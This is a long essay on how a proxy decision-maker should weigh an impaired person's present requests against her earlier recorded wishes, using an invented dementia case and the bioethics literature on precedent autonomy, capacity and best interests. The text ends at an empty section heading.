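# When an Impaired Person's Present Request Conflicts with Their Earlier Wishes

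## What is the conflict between earlier wishes and a present request?

People who lose some of their mental abilities, through dementia or a stroke for instance, sometimes ask for things they would have refused when they were well. For example, a man who guarded his savings all his life might want to send them to a stranger on the phone, or a woman might accept a treatment she declined in writing years before. Whoever acts for them then faces two incompatible wishes from the same person. Doctors, courts, banks and families all encounter this problem, and philosophers have argued about it since at least the 1980s.

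In this report, the *agent* is whoever or whatever acts for another person, the *principal*. The agent may be a relative, an institution or a piece of software. An *earlier wish* is a considered preference that the principal held or recorded while able to make the decision and free of pressure. A *present request* is what the principal asks for now, while impaired or under someone's influence.

### Ruth's requests

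Ruth is an invented example. She is 79 and has moderate Alzheimer's disease. While she was well she appointed an agent to manage her money and left some instructions. Nobody she had known for less than a year was to receive more than $1,000 without a call to her daughter. Her spare income was to go to her grandchildren's education, and her house to her children. She now asks her agent:

- to wire $38,000 to a "fraud investigator", who has told her on the telephone that the transfer will keep her savings safe;
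- to give $300 a month to a choir she has come to love;
- to have her will changed so that a new carer gets the house.

These requests all conflict with what she recorded, but in different ways. Her rule about strangers requires a telephone call before the wire but does not forbid it. The $300 gift to the choir conflicts with her instruction about spare income. It is under the $1,000 limit, at least if the limit applies to single payments, though four months of gifts would total $1,200. The new will would mean her children inherit less, but it would take nothing from Ruth while she lives, because a will has no effect until death.

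### The agent's authority and the principal's capacity

Ruth's agent acts under a *durable power of attorney*, a document that authorises someone to act for her and stays in force after she loses capacity. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute for US states, makes a power of attorney durable by default. An earlier model had the opposite default, and the drafters reversed it because they assumed that most people want a way to avoid guardianship, in which a court picks someone to take over. The Act covers property and money. Authority over medical care comes from other law, and usually from a separate document.

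The agent named in such a document cannot override the principal while she still has legal capacity, according to *Legal Documents*, an Alzheimer's Association guide for families. So the agent has to know what capacity is and whether Ruth has it.

*Capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In England and Wales, according to Cardiff University's *Mental capacity*, a person has it if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision. Writers on medical consent use a similar list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives as choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Appreciation, the least obvious of these, requires a person to believe that the facts apply to her. One confused patient understood the facts about her condition, in a sense, but did not believe they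 were about her. She could repeat back that her feet were gangrenous and that her surgeons feared for her life, and then talk about what she would do once her feet had healed.

Capacity is specific to a decision and a time, so the question "does Ruth have capacity?" has no single answer. Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who manages everyday choices but may be unable to decide about moving into a care home. Medication can cloud a person's thinking for a few hours, and an unfamiliar room can make moderate dementia worse. The Alzheimer's Association's *Legal planning* warns that the level of capacity the law requires also differs from one legal document to another. Ruth might be able to decide about the choir on a good morning but unable to think through the investigator's story that evening.

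Some theorists would go further and require more ability when a mistake would do more harm. On their view, Ruth could meet the threshold for the $300 decision but not for the $38,000 one, even if she made both on the same morning with the same abilities. Critics find this odd because a person's abilities don't shrink when the stakes rise. Defenders can answer that the threshold is partly meant to protect people, and that a one-in-ten chance of error matters more when the error is ruinous.

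Neither a diagnosis nor a strange choice is enough to show incapacity. A long-term dialysis patient who prefers death to more dialysis may be reasoning well from values that most patients do not share. This applies to Ruth too. If she has capacity to decide about the choir, and nobody has deceived or pressed her, her old instruction about spare income does not bind her. She has changed her mind, as anyone may, and the agent should pay. If she lacks capacity, someone else has final authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, her wishes still count even then, because how well a person's life goes depends a good deal on what she cares about.

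### The orthodox order of priority

Medical ethics and law have a standard answer to the question of how to decide for someone who has lost capacity, and it uses three tools. An *advance directive* is an instruction, made with capacity, about care to give or withhold after capacity is gone. (Some directives only name a decision-maker. The ones that specify treatment often go by the name "living will".) *Substituted judgment* means deciding as the person would have decided, in the circumstances at hand, if she had capacity. *Best interests* means deciding by what is best for her, which in practice has often meant generic goods such as comfort and freedom from pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the orthodox ranking:

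1. If there is a directive about the treatment, honour it.
2. If there is none, use substituted judgment, working from the person's past decisions and values.
3. If that is impossible, because she never had capacity or because nobody knows what she valued, use best interests.

The argument for this order starts from how doctors treat patients who have capacity. They defer to such a patient even when they think her choice is bad for her, so respect for her autonomy outranks concern for her welfare. According to the argument, that ranking should still hold after she loses capacity. The closest thing to deferring to her is then to carry out the decision she made in advance or, failing that, the one she would have made. The authority that her actual past decisions are supposed to have is called *precedent autonomy*.

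The commissioners included a similar preference in their model act on financial matters. An agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. The power of attorney cannot remove this duty. The drafters comment that putting expectations first better protects an incapacitated person's self-determination. Unless the power of attorney provides otherwise, the agent must also try to preserve the principal's estate plan, if the agent knows it and preserving it is consistent with her best interest. The West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* contains the rule on expectations almost word for word.

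The medical order makes most sense for unconscious patients, for whom judges first developed it. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the case of Karen Quinlan, who was in a coma and on life support, and whose father wanted authority over her treatment. *Court and the End of Life* quotes the judges asking what Karen would choose if she were "miraculously lucid for an interval" and could see her own condition. They had no doubt that she could choose to stop the machines, and they left the choice to her father's best judgment of what she would have wanted. A commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center treats this test as a forerunner of modern substituted judgment. The ruling also required her doctors, and then a hospital ethics committee, to agree that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", according to Justia's text of *In Re Quinlan*.

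The judges had to imagine what Karen would ask for because she could ask for nothing. That also made it safe to rank her earlier values first, since she had no present wish for those values to override. (Substituted judgment has an older ancestor in property law, where the owner was often awake. In 1816 Lord Eldon, the English Lord Chancellor, was already considering what a mentally ill man's surplus income might do for his relatives. But the medical ranking took shape around comas.)

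Dementia is different because a person may lose the ability to make complex decisions years before she loses the ability to enjoy things, form attachments and ask for what she wants. Philosophers usually discuss a patient who once asked not to live on with dementia and now seems content, as in Ronald Dworkin's case of a woman called Margo. Ruth's situation is less grave but has the same structure. If an agent extends the orthodox order to her money, and she lacks capacity for all three decisions, the agent will follow the record each time. Hardly anyone will object to this for the wire, but for the choir the agent would be using a rule made for silent patients to overrule a woman who is asking for something harmless that she loves.

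The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, did not accept this ranking. Its report *Dementia* (2009) concluded that past and present wishes both express a person's autonomy, and that neither should automatically take priority. The Council was commenting on the law of England and Wales, which already differs from the ranking. There, a decision for someone without capacity must be in her best interests, and the decision-maker must take both past and present wishes into account, although a properly made advance refusal of treatment is binding. Where the wishes conflict, the Council wanted people to weigh how strong they are, how much the decision matters and how much distress it is causing.

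Those are sensible things to weigh, and they favour the choir because the sum is modest and Ruth's wish is strong. But they don't fully explain the problem with the wire, which is how Ruth came to want to send it. She may want to send the $38,000 even more than she wants to support the choir, and a refusal may upset her more.

### Incapacity, deception and pressure

Before accepting a patient's consent, doctors often check that she has capacity, that someone has told her the relevant facts, that she has understood them, and that her choice is voluntary. These conditions are separate because a choice can fail one and meet the others. Similarly, a request about money can go wrong because the principal has lost capacity, because someone has deceived her, or because someone she trusts or depends on is pressuring her.

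A request can result from lost capacity alone, without anyone lying to the person or pressuring them. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to pay the choir's subscription. She paid it yesterday and again this morning, but she cannot remember either payment long enough to take it into account.

Suppose a 45-year-old accountant in excellent health gets a call that appears to come from his bank. The caller knows his account number and tells him that thieves are emptying the account. The accountant reasons correctly from this false claim and moves his money to the "safe" account he has been given. A capacity assessment would find his abilities intact.

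Pressure can work on someone who has neither defect. For example, a widower recovering from a broken hip depends on his carer for meals and washing, and she lets him know that she will leave unless he changes his will. He is clear-headed and knows exactly what he is signing and how it will affect his children, but he signs because he is afraid of being alone. *Undue influence* is the legal name for pressure, or exploitation of trust, that replaces a person's own choice with someone else's. Public.Law's *California Welfare and Institutions Code Section 15610.70* gives the definition California uses in elder abuse cases, in which incapacity is only one sign of vulnerability on a list that also includes injury, emotional distress, isolation and dependency.

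These defects call for different responses. Someone who has lost capacity may need to be asked at a better time of day or given a simpler explanation. If neither helps, another person may need to decide. The accountant needs accurate information, preferably from his real bank on a number he looked up himself. The widower needs a private conversation and care from someone else. An agent who treats every bad request as a sign of incapacity will wrongly take control of all his affairs away from a deceived but capable person, or wrongly accept the widower's new will because he passed a memory test.

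In someone like Ruth, the defects tend to occur together. Poor memory makes her easier to deceive and the deception harder to correct, since she may accept a correction at noon and forget it by evening. Because she depends on a carer, the carer can threaten to withhold help. An agent still has reason to ask about each defect separately.

### Changed values and mistaken facts

One question separates the wire from the choir. Would Ruth still ask for this if she had the facts right?

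She wants to send the $38,000 because she wants her savings to be safe, and sending it will lose them. The request fails by her own present aims. An agent who declines it does not need to rank the earlier Ruth above the present one, or to hold any view about precedent autonomy, because the two want the same thing. Nor is the agent imposing prudence on someone with unusual tastes. On the account of rationality that most writers on capacity favour, a choice should serve the person's own ends, whatever they are, and the wire does not serve Ruth's. (It would be a different case if she knew the man was a swindler and wanted him to have the money anyway.)

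Ruth's wish to give some of her money to the choir may well involve no error that someone could correct. She knows what the choir is and has sung with it. Her priorities have changed, and singing now matters more to her than school fees. This is a real conflict between an earlier wish and a present one, and the philosophical dispute is about cases like it.

Dementia makes this distinction harder to draw, though. If Ruth favours the choir because she believes that her grandchildren have finished their education, she is making a factual mistake, and the agent can correct it and ask again. If she has forgotten that she has grandchildren, the change is much harder to classify. She may have stopped caring about them, or she may still care but not remember whom she cares about. The agent might learn something from how she responds to a photograph of them.

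A person who lacks capacity can also still hold real values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on advance directives explains that someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can keep genuine convictions while being too confused to act on them. Ruth may lack the capacity to set up a regular gift because she cannot say what her monthly income is, and still care about the choir as much as she has ever cared about anything.

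The request about the house is the hardest to classify, because Ruth could make it for quite different reasons. She may have grown fond of the carer. The carer may have told her, falsely, that her children have stopped visiting, or may have hinted that she will leave. Ruth may not remember that the house was meant for her children. To tell these apart, the agent has to find out what Ruth believes about her children, who was in the room when she first raised the idea, and whether she asks for the same thing on another day when the carer is out. Even then, more than one reason may apply, since a carer can exploit real affection.

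## Why might earlier wishes govern?

Suppose Ruth lacks the capacity to set up the choir payments, but her wish to make them involves no factual mistake. An agent who refuses her because of a plan she made years ago and no longer remembers needs a reason why that plan still counts. The best-known reason comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who developed it in a 1986 article and then in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993).

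### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) reports that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known.

Dworkin imagined that Margo, while well, had signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He thought that if she then fell dangerously ill, her doctors should let her die, and that this would both respect her autonomy and be in her best interests. Most writers instead see a conflict between respect for her autonomy, which favours following the directive, and concern for her welfare, which favours treatment. Dworkin argued for his two claims separately, and one could fail without the other.

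### The argument from autonomy

One reason to respect a choice that looks bad for the person making it is that people usually know their own interests better than others do. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) rejected this argument, which he called the evidentiary view, because we also respect choices that people themselves believe are against their interests. Many smokers would rather not smoke, and a patient may turn down treatment he knows he needs so that somebody else can have it. If autonomy were only a way of promoting welfare, it would be hard to explain why we let these people go ahead.

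His own answer was the integrity view, which holds that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. On this view, a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a lifesaving blood transfusion because he has a right to live by his values, even if his doctors don't share them. People have this right even when they act inconsistently, as when someone fanatical about his health smokes anyway. The right depends on a person's ability to run his life by a scheme of values, even if he wastes that ability.

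On the evidentiary view, earlier wishes have little authority over someone with dementia, since people are poor judges of what would be good for them in a condition they have never experienced. On the integrity view, they have a lot, because someone who dreads being kept alive with dementia usually dreads what it would do to the character of her whole life, and a living will is her decision about that. Dworkin applied this view to money too, giving the example of a person who directs that his property go to charity rather than pay for his care.

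The natural objection is that autonomy protects only present decisions, and that an old decision lapses once the person wants something else. Dworkin replied with variations on a Witness who signs a document refusing blood even if he later begs for it:

- The Witness is of sound mind when he needs the blood, and he pleads for it. His doctors should give it to him.
- The accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he demands the blood. He will recover his senses and be appalled if he got it. Here, Dworkin thought, giving the blood would violate his autonomy.
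- He is of sound mind and wants to live, but his doctors are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. They should still give him the blood.

The doctors expect the same regret in the second and third cases, so regret cannot explain why the answers differ. Dworkin's explanation was that a person who made a decision with the relevant capacity can cancel it only while he has that capacity. Margo did not change her mind before she lost hers, so her directive stands whatever she asks for now.

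Unlike Margo, however, the deranged Witness will recover. Dworkin thought the Witness's later regret mattered only because it would confirm that he had never changed his mind. But suppose the derangement is permanent, and that with the transfusion he would live cheerfully for another twenty years without ever again holding the belief that forbids it. Anyone who now feels less sure about withholding the blood was relying on more than his lack of capacity. Perhaps they were thinking of the believer who would have to live with what the doctors had done. Dementia resembles the permanent case, which the three variations don't settle.

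Carter attacks the integrity view itself. Illness, bereavement and world events disrupt people's plans, and things that once seemed central to who they were lose their appeal. If nobody can give a life overall unity, it is odd to base a right on the capacity to do so. This seems to me a good objection to the idea that a life should be one coherent story. Dworkin could fall back on the weaker claim that people are entitled to direct their own lives, including by deciding in advance about periods when they will be unable to decide for themselves. That would still support advance directives, but it gives less support to the idea that a happy but uncharacteristic last few years would spoil everything before them.

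Dworkin admitted that his conclusion was austere and would outrage many people. He allowed that there might be good reasons, including humane ones, to save a patient who pleads for his life. He insisted only that acting on them would violate the patient's autonomy.

### How much a person must have lost

Failing a capacity test for one decision is not enough to put earlier wishes in charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on advance directives, that kind of lapse gives nobody permission to discount a person's present welfare in favour of what used to matter to her. What she must have lost, for Dworkin, is a general ability to act from conviction or a sense of who she is. On his view, someone who still has values but is too confused to act on any of them has lost it. (Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the entry, disagrees.)

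Some people lack capacity for the decision at hand but are still in charge of their lives in Dworkin's general sense. Under the orthodox order of priority, their incapacity means their agent should turn to the record of their earlier wishes, but Dworkin's argument gives that record no special authority while they remain in charge of their lives.

Dworkin suggested judging whether a person can still give structure to a continuing life by looking at whether her choices are reasonably stable, fit the general character of her earlier life, and are about as consistent as other people's. Someone who wants contradictory things in successive lucid periods has lost this ability, because it can't come and go. He added that a radical break with her earlier values is perhaps also a sign of loss.

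I would drop that last sign. If breaking with your old values is evidence that you can no longer revise them, earlier wishes will automatically prevail in almost every serious conflict. Healthy people convert to religions and leave marriages, and nobody takes this as proof that they can no longer run their lives. A fairer test would be whether the new commitment is stable and fits with what else the person now does and cares about.

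Even Margo may not be over the threshold. Hawkins (2014) points out in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* that although Dworkin said he would discuss only the last stage of Alzheimer's disease, his examples look more like the middle stage.

### The argument from best interests

Dworkin's second argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are interests in having good experiences and avoiding bad ones, such as enjoying a meal or not being bored. *Critical interests* are interests in having what one values come true, whether or not one experiences it. A parent has a critical interest in her child doing well, including in a country she will never visit. The argument then goes roughly like this:

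1. Critical interests matter more than experiential ones to how well a person's life goes.
2. Other people can still satisfy a critical interest after the person has stopped thinking about it. Nobody can give a grown woman the pleasure she once wanted from her dolls. But if a sailor loved his wooden boat, someone can preserve it for his sake even after he has died.
3. Margo's critical interests are still hers. She is the same person, and she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole that would replace the one in her directive.
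4. Her contentment is an experiential interest, so it does not cancel the critical interest in avoiding a life that ends in dementia.

Dworkin compared the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which affects how good the whole play is.

The third step needs an explanation of why old ambitions usually lapse. Hawkins gives the example of Fariya, who spends years wanting to publish her poems, then becomes a critic and is glad that she never did. Publishing them now would do her no good. A defender of Dworkin can say that Fariya renounced her ambition, whereas someone with dementia just gradually forgets hers. This distinction seems right, if incomplete, and an agent can look for evidence of which happened. On this view, Ruth's old plan has lapsed if she decided while she was well that the grandchildren had enough money, but it still stands if it only faded along with her memory.

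The first step is too strong, because even if critical interests are generally weightier, it doesn't follow that each of them outweighs every experiential interest. A critical interest can be slight, like a hope that the local football club will win the league, and an experiential interest can be very serious, like an interest in avoiding months of pain. Margo's critical interest also may not be as weighty as Dworkin supposed. Jaworska argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life.

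### Can something be good for a person who no longer cares about it?

Hawkins denies that past desires, even critical ones, help to determine what is good for a person now. Her main premise is that a person's good cannot be alien to that person. Something is intrinsically good for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. The response could be pleasure, approval, or something else she experiences as positive.

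People do not always like what they should choose. A child who hates broccoli may have good reason to eat it, because it keeps her healthy enough to play football, which she loves. But if broccoli never led to anything she responded to, it would be hard to see what good it did her. Hawkins finds this idea behind several rival theories of welfare. The tennis champion John McEnroe described feeling empty after reaching the top of his sport, and philosophers have used his case as evidence that getting what you want may not be good for you.

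The principle implies that death is not good now for a patient who enjoys her life and fears dying. A defender of Dworkin could reply that death benefits her over her life as a whole, though not at any particular time within it. Hawkins thinks we should accept such timeless benefits only as a last resort, because it is so strange for something to benefit a person during her life without benefiting her at any moment of it.

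Hawkins's principle seems to imply that preserving a dead sailor's boat does him no good, because he can't respond to anything. Some people will reject the principle for that reason. I still find it more convincing than step 2 of Dworkin's argument, at least for a patient who is awake and frightened. But it concerns only welfare, and Hawkins takes no position on whether respect for autonomy should come first, so Dworkin's first argument is unaffected.

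The principle also counts less heavily against Ruth's old plan than against Margo's directive. Margo would presumably be terrified if she were told why nobody was giving her antibiotics, but Ruth might be delighted to hear that her money was paying for her granddaughter's college, even if she had forgotten arranging it. The agent can find out by telling her, and if she is delighted, the education fund could still be good for her by Hawkins's standard.

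### McMahan and the dominant part of a life

Jeff McMahan reaches Dworkin's conclusion but gives up part of Dworkin's argument. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he describes a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work. In the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, she signs a directive refusing life-supporting treatment once she is no longer competent. Later she gets pneumonia, which penicillin would probably cure. She is content, has forgotten the directive and says she wants to live.

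McMahan agrees that the directive gives her doctors a reason to let her die. Most of us think that respect for people includes carrying out their wishes about their property and bodies after death, and he sees no reason to treat their wishes about dementia differently. He also thinks that her present preference is not autonomous and so does not cancel the earlier one. But he doubts that dying is good for her now. What is good for a child depends mostly on what the child is like at the time, and the same may be true of someone with dementia.

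He calls this a *time-relative interest*. How much reason a person has, for her own sake, to care about another stage of her life depends on how closely her mind and brain at the two times are connected. In severe dementia those connections are weak, so the later patient has little stake in how well her last years fit with the rest of her life. As Hawkins explains, getting the antibiotics is in her time-relative interest.

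According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, McMahan gives priority to the earlier self because she is rational and autonomous, and because she represents the dominant part of the patient's life, which is longer, more substantial and more unified. He also thinks a severely demented patient's interest in continuing to live is not very strong.

Length alone gives little support for letting the earlier wishes govern. Nobody thinks that a woman who converts at seventy should defer to her first sixty-nine years. McMahan can answer that the convert is still autonomous, but then his argument depends mostly on autonomy, and we must again ask how much of it a person must have lost before her earlier wishes govern. The weak connections are also a problem for him. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that, if he is consistent about them, he should conclude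 that the doctors should not follow the directive.

In any case, his conclusion is about a patient who has lost the mental capacities that make someone a person, and whose remaining interests are slight. Ruth goes to choir, has come to love it and wants to support it. We would need a good deal of evidence to show that she fits this description.

### Later defences

John Davis, in *Precedent Autonomy and Subsequent Consent* (2004), tries to defend precedent autonomy without ranking one part of a life above another. When a person has two conflicting preferences, she may have a third about which should be followed. Davis calls this a *resolution preference* and argues that respecting her autonomy means following it, even if she held it only in the past. Someone who writes "treat me as I ask now, even if I ask for something different when I am confused" has a resolution preference, but someone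 who writes only "no antibiotics" may never have considered the conflict.

People can also change their minds about resolution preferences, or forget them, so Davis still needs an account of when a later change counts, which Dworkin's threshold was meant to provide. But the idea does help an agent interpret a document, because an instruction that covers the principal's later objection is better evidence of what she wanted in that event than one that doesn't mention it.

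Paul Menzel and Bonnie Steinbock, in *Advance Directives, Dementia, and Physician-Assisted Death* (2013), agree with Dworkin that critical interests persist after a person stops experiencing them. They propose a sliding scale rather than a threshold. A directive by an informed and competent person gains authority as she becomes less able to form new critical interests and to enjoy her life. On this view, Margo's happiness weakens her directive without cancelling it. I think this is more plausible than Dworkin's position, because people decline gradually and it would be surprising if the authority of their earlier wishes jumped from none to full at some point. But two conscientious agents could place the same person at different points on the scale.

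### Specific instructions and inferred values

Dworkin wrote that a right to precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision that anticipated the person's present circumstances. He mentions a family who persuaded a judge to end a man's treatment by arguing that he had been vigorous and had loved physical activity. That may be good evidence of the man's values, but he had not made the decision himself. Autonomy is supposed to let people shape their own lives, so relatives cannot exercise it for them by choosing the life they consider most in character. Dworkin accepted that the right does not apply to the great majority of people with dementia, who have made no such decision.

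The orthodox order treats substituted judgment as a way of respecting autonomy. Surprisingly, Dworkin treats guesses about what a person would have chosen only as evidence about her best interests. These guesses still matter a great deal, because he thinks her best interests depend largely on her critical interests. Hawkins attacks this argument. If she is right, inferred values lose the authority that Dworkin gave them, and only the person's actual decisions remain authoritative.

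The earlier decision should also be informed. Hawkins gives the example of a woman who knew that some people with dementia are happy and refused treatment anyway. Someone who expected only misery, but turned out to be happy, like Margo, did not really make a decision about the life she now has.

### The choir and the education fund

Ruth's agent should first ask whether she is still running her own life in Dworkin's general sense. She may well be if she has asked for the choir payments steadily for months and they fit how she now spends her time. Then his argument supports making the payments, even if she could not pass a capacity test for setting up a regular gift.

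Suppose she has lost that general ability. Her instruction about spare income is an actual decision, which is more than most people leave. But as far as the record shows, she did not consider what should happen if she came to love something new. Her reason for giving the instruction also matters a lot.

Perhaps Ruth left school at fourteen, cleaned offices at night to put her daughter through university, and told everyone that no grandchild of hers would ever leave school for lack of money. Then the education fund expresses one of the main commitments of her life and is clearly a critical interest. Or perhaps a financial adviser asked what she wanted to do with the money left over each month, and she said the grandchildren could probably use it. In that case the fund was a passing budget rule, which she would have changed the following year if the roof had leaked. Dworkin's argument gives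 such a rule hardly any weight against something she now loves. If she had joined the choir while she was well, she would probably have paid for it first and sent the grandchildren the rest.

Even in the first version, Ruth's interest is in her grandchildren getting an education, which doesn't require every spare dollar. The choir would cost $3,600 a year. If the fund can pay the fees without that money, the agent can support the choir and still satisfy her critical interest. If a granddaughter would have to leave college without the $3,600, Dworkin's argument favours the fund. The agent should then find out whether Ruth could keep singing with a smaller gift or none.

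## Why might the present request govern?

Even if the facts were as unfavourable to the choir as possible and Dworkin's argument favoured the education fund, several philosophers would still have the agent pay the choir, or at least take Ruth's present wish as seriously as the record of her earlier one. Their reasons range from what can still benefit Ruth to whether she is even the person who wrote the instruction.

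### Past interests and present patients

An agent deciding today can change only the rest of Ruth's life. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser (1986), in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, built much of her case against advance directives on this point. A patient who no longer understands or values a choice she once made gains nothing when others carry it out, and doing so may harm her. People with capacity keep adjusting their plans as their lives change. Someone who expected life in a wheelchair to be unbearable may discover after an accident that it isn't, and can say so. People who have lost capacity change too, but they can no longer update their decisions.

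Dresser wanted the law to look at "present best interests" instead. The decision-maker would study the patient's life as she experiences it, including what she enjoys, what hurts or frightens her, and what abilities she might regain. This can favour stopping treatment as well as giving it, since someone who once asked for every possible treatment may now find it a torment. In 1985 the New Jersey Supreme Court wrote that doctors should keep treating even a patient in severe pain if he had earlier asked to be kept alive regardless. Dresser thought this was simplistic.

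She also distrusted other people's reports of what a patient used to want. Earle Spring was 78, senile but fully conscious, and needed dialysis. He sometimes resisted it and staff had to sedate him, but his doctors thought he could live another five years. In 1980 Massachusetts's highest court allowed his family to stop the dialysis because his wife and son said he would have wanted that. The court cited no clear evidence of his earlier wishes. He had accepted dialysis while apparently still competent, and according to press reports he had told his nurses he wanted to live. Ruth's agent has a similar reason for caution, because the person most likely to remember how much the education fund meant to Ruth is her daughter, and the fund may pay for her daughter's children.

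Dresser's standard supports Ruth's request for the choir but not her request for the wire. Dresser borrows a distinction from the philosopher Tom Regan between what a patient likes or wants and what contributes to her well-being whether she wants it or not. Ruth wants the choir, and it also contributes to her well-being. The wire would briefly relieve her fear but leave her with $38,000 less to live on.

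It is unclear, however, why an agent may override Ruth's old choice just because it is bad for her, when doctors may not override a capable patient's choice on that ground. Vogelstein tries to explain this in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*. He argues that respect for autonomy requires us to honour only the desires a person has now and holds competently. His example is Jane, a cheerful woman with severe dementia who once refused all life-saving treatment because she dreaded "withering away". She no longer has any of the attitudes behind that refusal, and she has no competent wish about antibiotics either way. Respect for autonomy therefore does not settle whether to treat her, and the decision should rest on her well-being. Vogelstein does not count a desire as competent if it rests on a poor understanding of the facts, so his view does not support the wire.

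John Davis, who defends precedent autonomy, thinks old desires seem irrelevant only because a newer competent desire has usually replaced them. Jane has no newer competent desire. Defenders of earlier wishes also point out that we carry out the wills of the dead. Vogelstein replies that a will may bind us because it transfers property, or because society has promised to enforce it, and neither reason depends on the dead person's autonomy. If he is right, wills are a poor model for Ruth's instruction about spare income. As far as the record shows, she has said she wants the money to go to her grandchildren but has not given it to them.

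Vogelstein thinks that relatively few patients without capacity have lost their old desires. As evidence of such a loss, he would look for a consistent failure to understand, remember or affirm those desires. So Ruth's agent should not conclude that she has stopped caring about her grandchildren's education just because she hasn't mentioned it lately.

### Changing one's mind and losing a value

Dworkin could answer Dresser that other people can still satisfy an old critical interest, but the difference between renouncing an ambition and forgetting it does not fully explain which old interests still count. Franklin-Hall (2024) gives a better explanation in *Remaining True to Ourselves*. Normally we go by a person's current values because they reflect her latest judgment, which replaces her earlier ones. She is *answerable* for the change, meaning it makes sense to ask her why she no longer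 thinks what she once did. This is true even of someone who gradually dropped an old ideal while she was busy, provided she could still have thought about it.

But if a person loses an old value because dementia has destroyed her ability to understand and appreciate why it mattered, she has not revised it. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". The old value still reflects her last considered judgment, so it still counts, alongside whatever she has come to care about since.

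One of Franklin-Hall's examples is close to Ruth's. Ms. Bell has fairly advanced dementia and has been joyfully giving family heirlooms to neighbours and friends. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her, but when her daughter reminds her of this, she usually jokes and changes the subject. On Franklin-Hall's account, she may have an interest in keeping the heirlooms in the family and another in giving them away. To weigh the two, he would ask what Ms. Bell would have wanted for herself just before she became ill, if she could have watched her present self with sympathy and known that she would soon be in her position.

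On this view, a commitment does not stay in force merely because the person has forgotten it. A woman who loses all memory of her past in an accident, but is otherwise unimpaired, can hear about her old commitments and decide whether to keep them. Ruth's agent can likewise tell her about the fund and why she set it up, and he should do so more than once. If she understands him and says that the grandchildren can get jobs and she would rather sing, she has revised her plan, even though she needed reminding that she had one. If she cannot see why anybody would care about school fees, the old commitment still counts.

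Hawkins would deny the old commitment even that claim, at least with regard to Ruth's welfare, if Ruth would no longer respond to it. Franklin-Hall objects with a story about Jay, who abandoned his family twenty-five years ago and has written to his daughter to apologise. He wants her forgiveness more than anything else. By the time she calls to forgive him, he is so ill that he lets the call go to voicemail, and her message only annoys him. He dies without recovering. Hawkins's principle implies that being forgiven did Jay no good. Franklin-Hall thinks it did, because we should ask how Jay would have responded if he had been himself.

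That seems right about Jay, but it helps less with dementia than Franklin-Hall suggests. Jay still has his wish for forgiveness while he is ill, as a man still loves his wife while he is asleep. Someone with advanced dementia may have no such underlying wishes left. Franklin-Hall calls it a short step from a person's present dispositions to values she never revised, but Dresser and Hawkins refuse to take that step.

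### What people don't know when they write a directive

Dresser also objected that people write directives without knowing enough. They cannot foresee every medical crisis or what treatments will exist. They also choose without the continuing conversations with family and doctors that help patients work out what their values imply. She applied her criticism to Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), arguing that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she added that our duties to people with disabilities support limiting what a directive can control.

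Fear also distorts how people imagine life with dementia. Vulliermet and Kenis (2024) argue in *That was just your life* that the public picture of dementia comes mostly from its most severe forms, and that people rely on this picture when they write directives. They discuss the film *Still Alice*, in which a linguistics professor with early-onset Alzheimer's disease records a video telling her future self to take a fatal dose of sleeping pills. She finds it much later, just after a happy call in which she helped her daughter rehearse a play. She starts to follow the instructions without understanding them, but her carer arrives and she forgets what she was doing. Vulliermet and Kenis suggest that there may be more reason to be glad than sorry that her plan failed, though some viewers will wish it had succeeded.

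In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Walsh (2020) argues that dementia is a *transformative experience*, one that people cannot properly imagine beforehand and that changes what they care about. Having a first child is the usual example. Walsh concludes that the new preferences dementia brings are legitimate and deserve weight. She adds that clinicians already tend to give them weight, regardless of what philosophers recommend.

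The comparison with parenthood also suggests a reply. Franklin-Hall imagines Don, who meant to stay a bachelor and is now delighted with his wife and child. Don finds his old outlook alien, but he can still see what appealed to him about having no family responsibilities. A person with dementia may be unable to see what appealed to her about her old outlook. Franklin-Hall accepts that living with dementia can teach her things her earlier self didn't know. But he thinks we can sometimes tell that the change came from damage, for instance when someone stops caring about the people she loved. Both selves then lack important knowledge, because the earlier one didn't know what dementia would be like and the later one no longer knows what her old commitment meant.

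This argument is stronger against Margo's directive than against Ruth's instructions. Ruth knew what school fees cost and why she wanted to pay them, but she could not have known how much she would value an hour's singing once she could no longer follow a novel or cook a meal. That is a good reason to make room for the choir. It casts no doubt on her rule about strangers, which she presumably made to guard against calls like the one she has now had from the "fraud investigator".

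### Valuing and wanting

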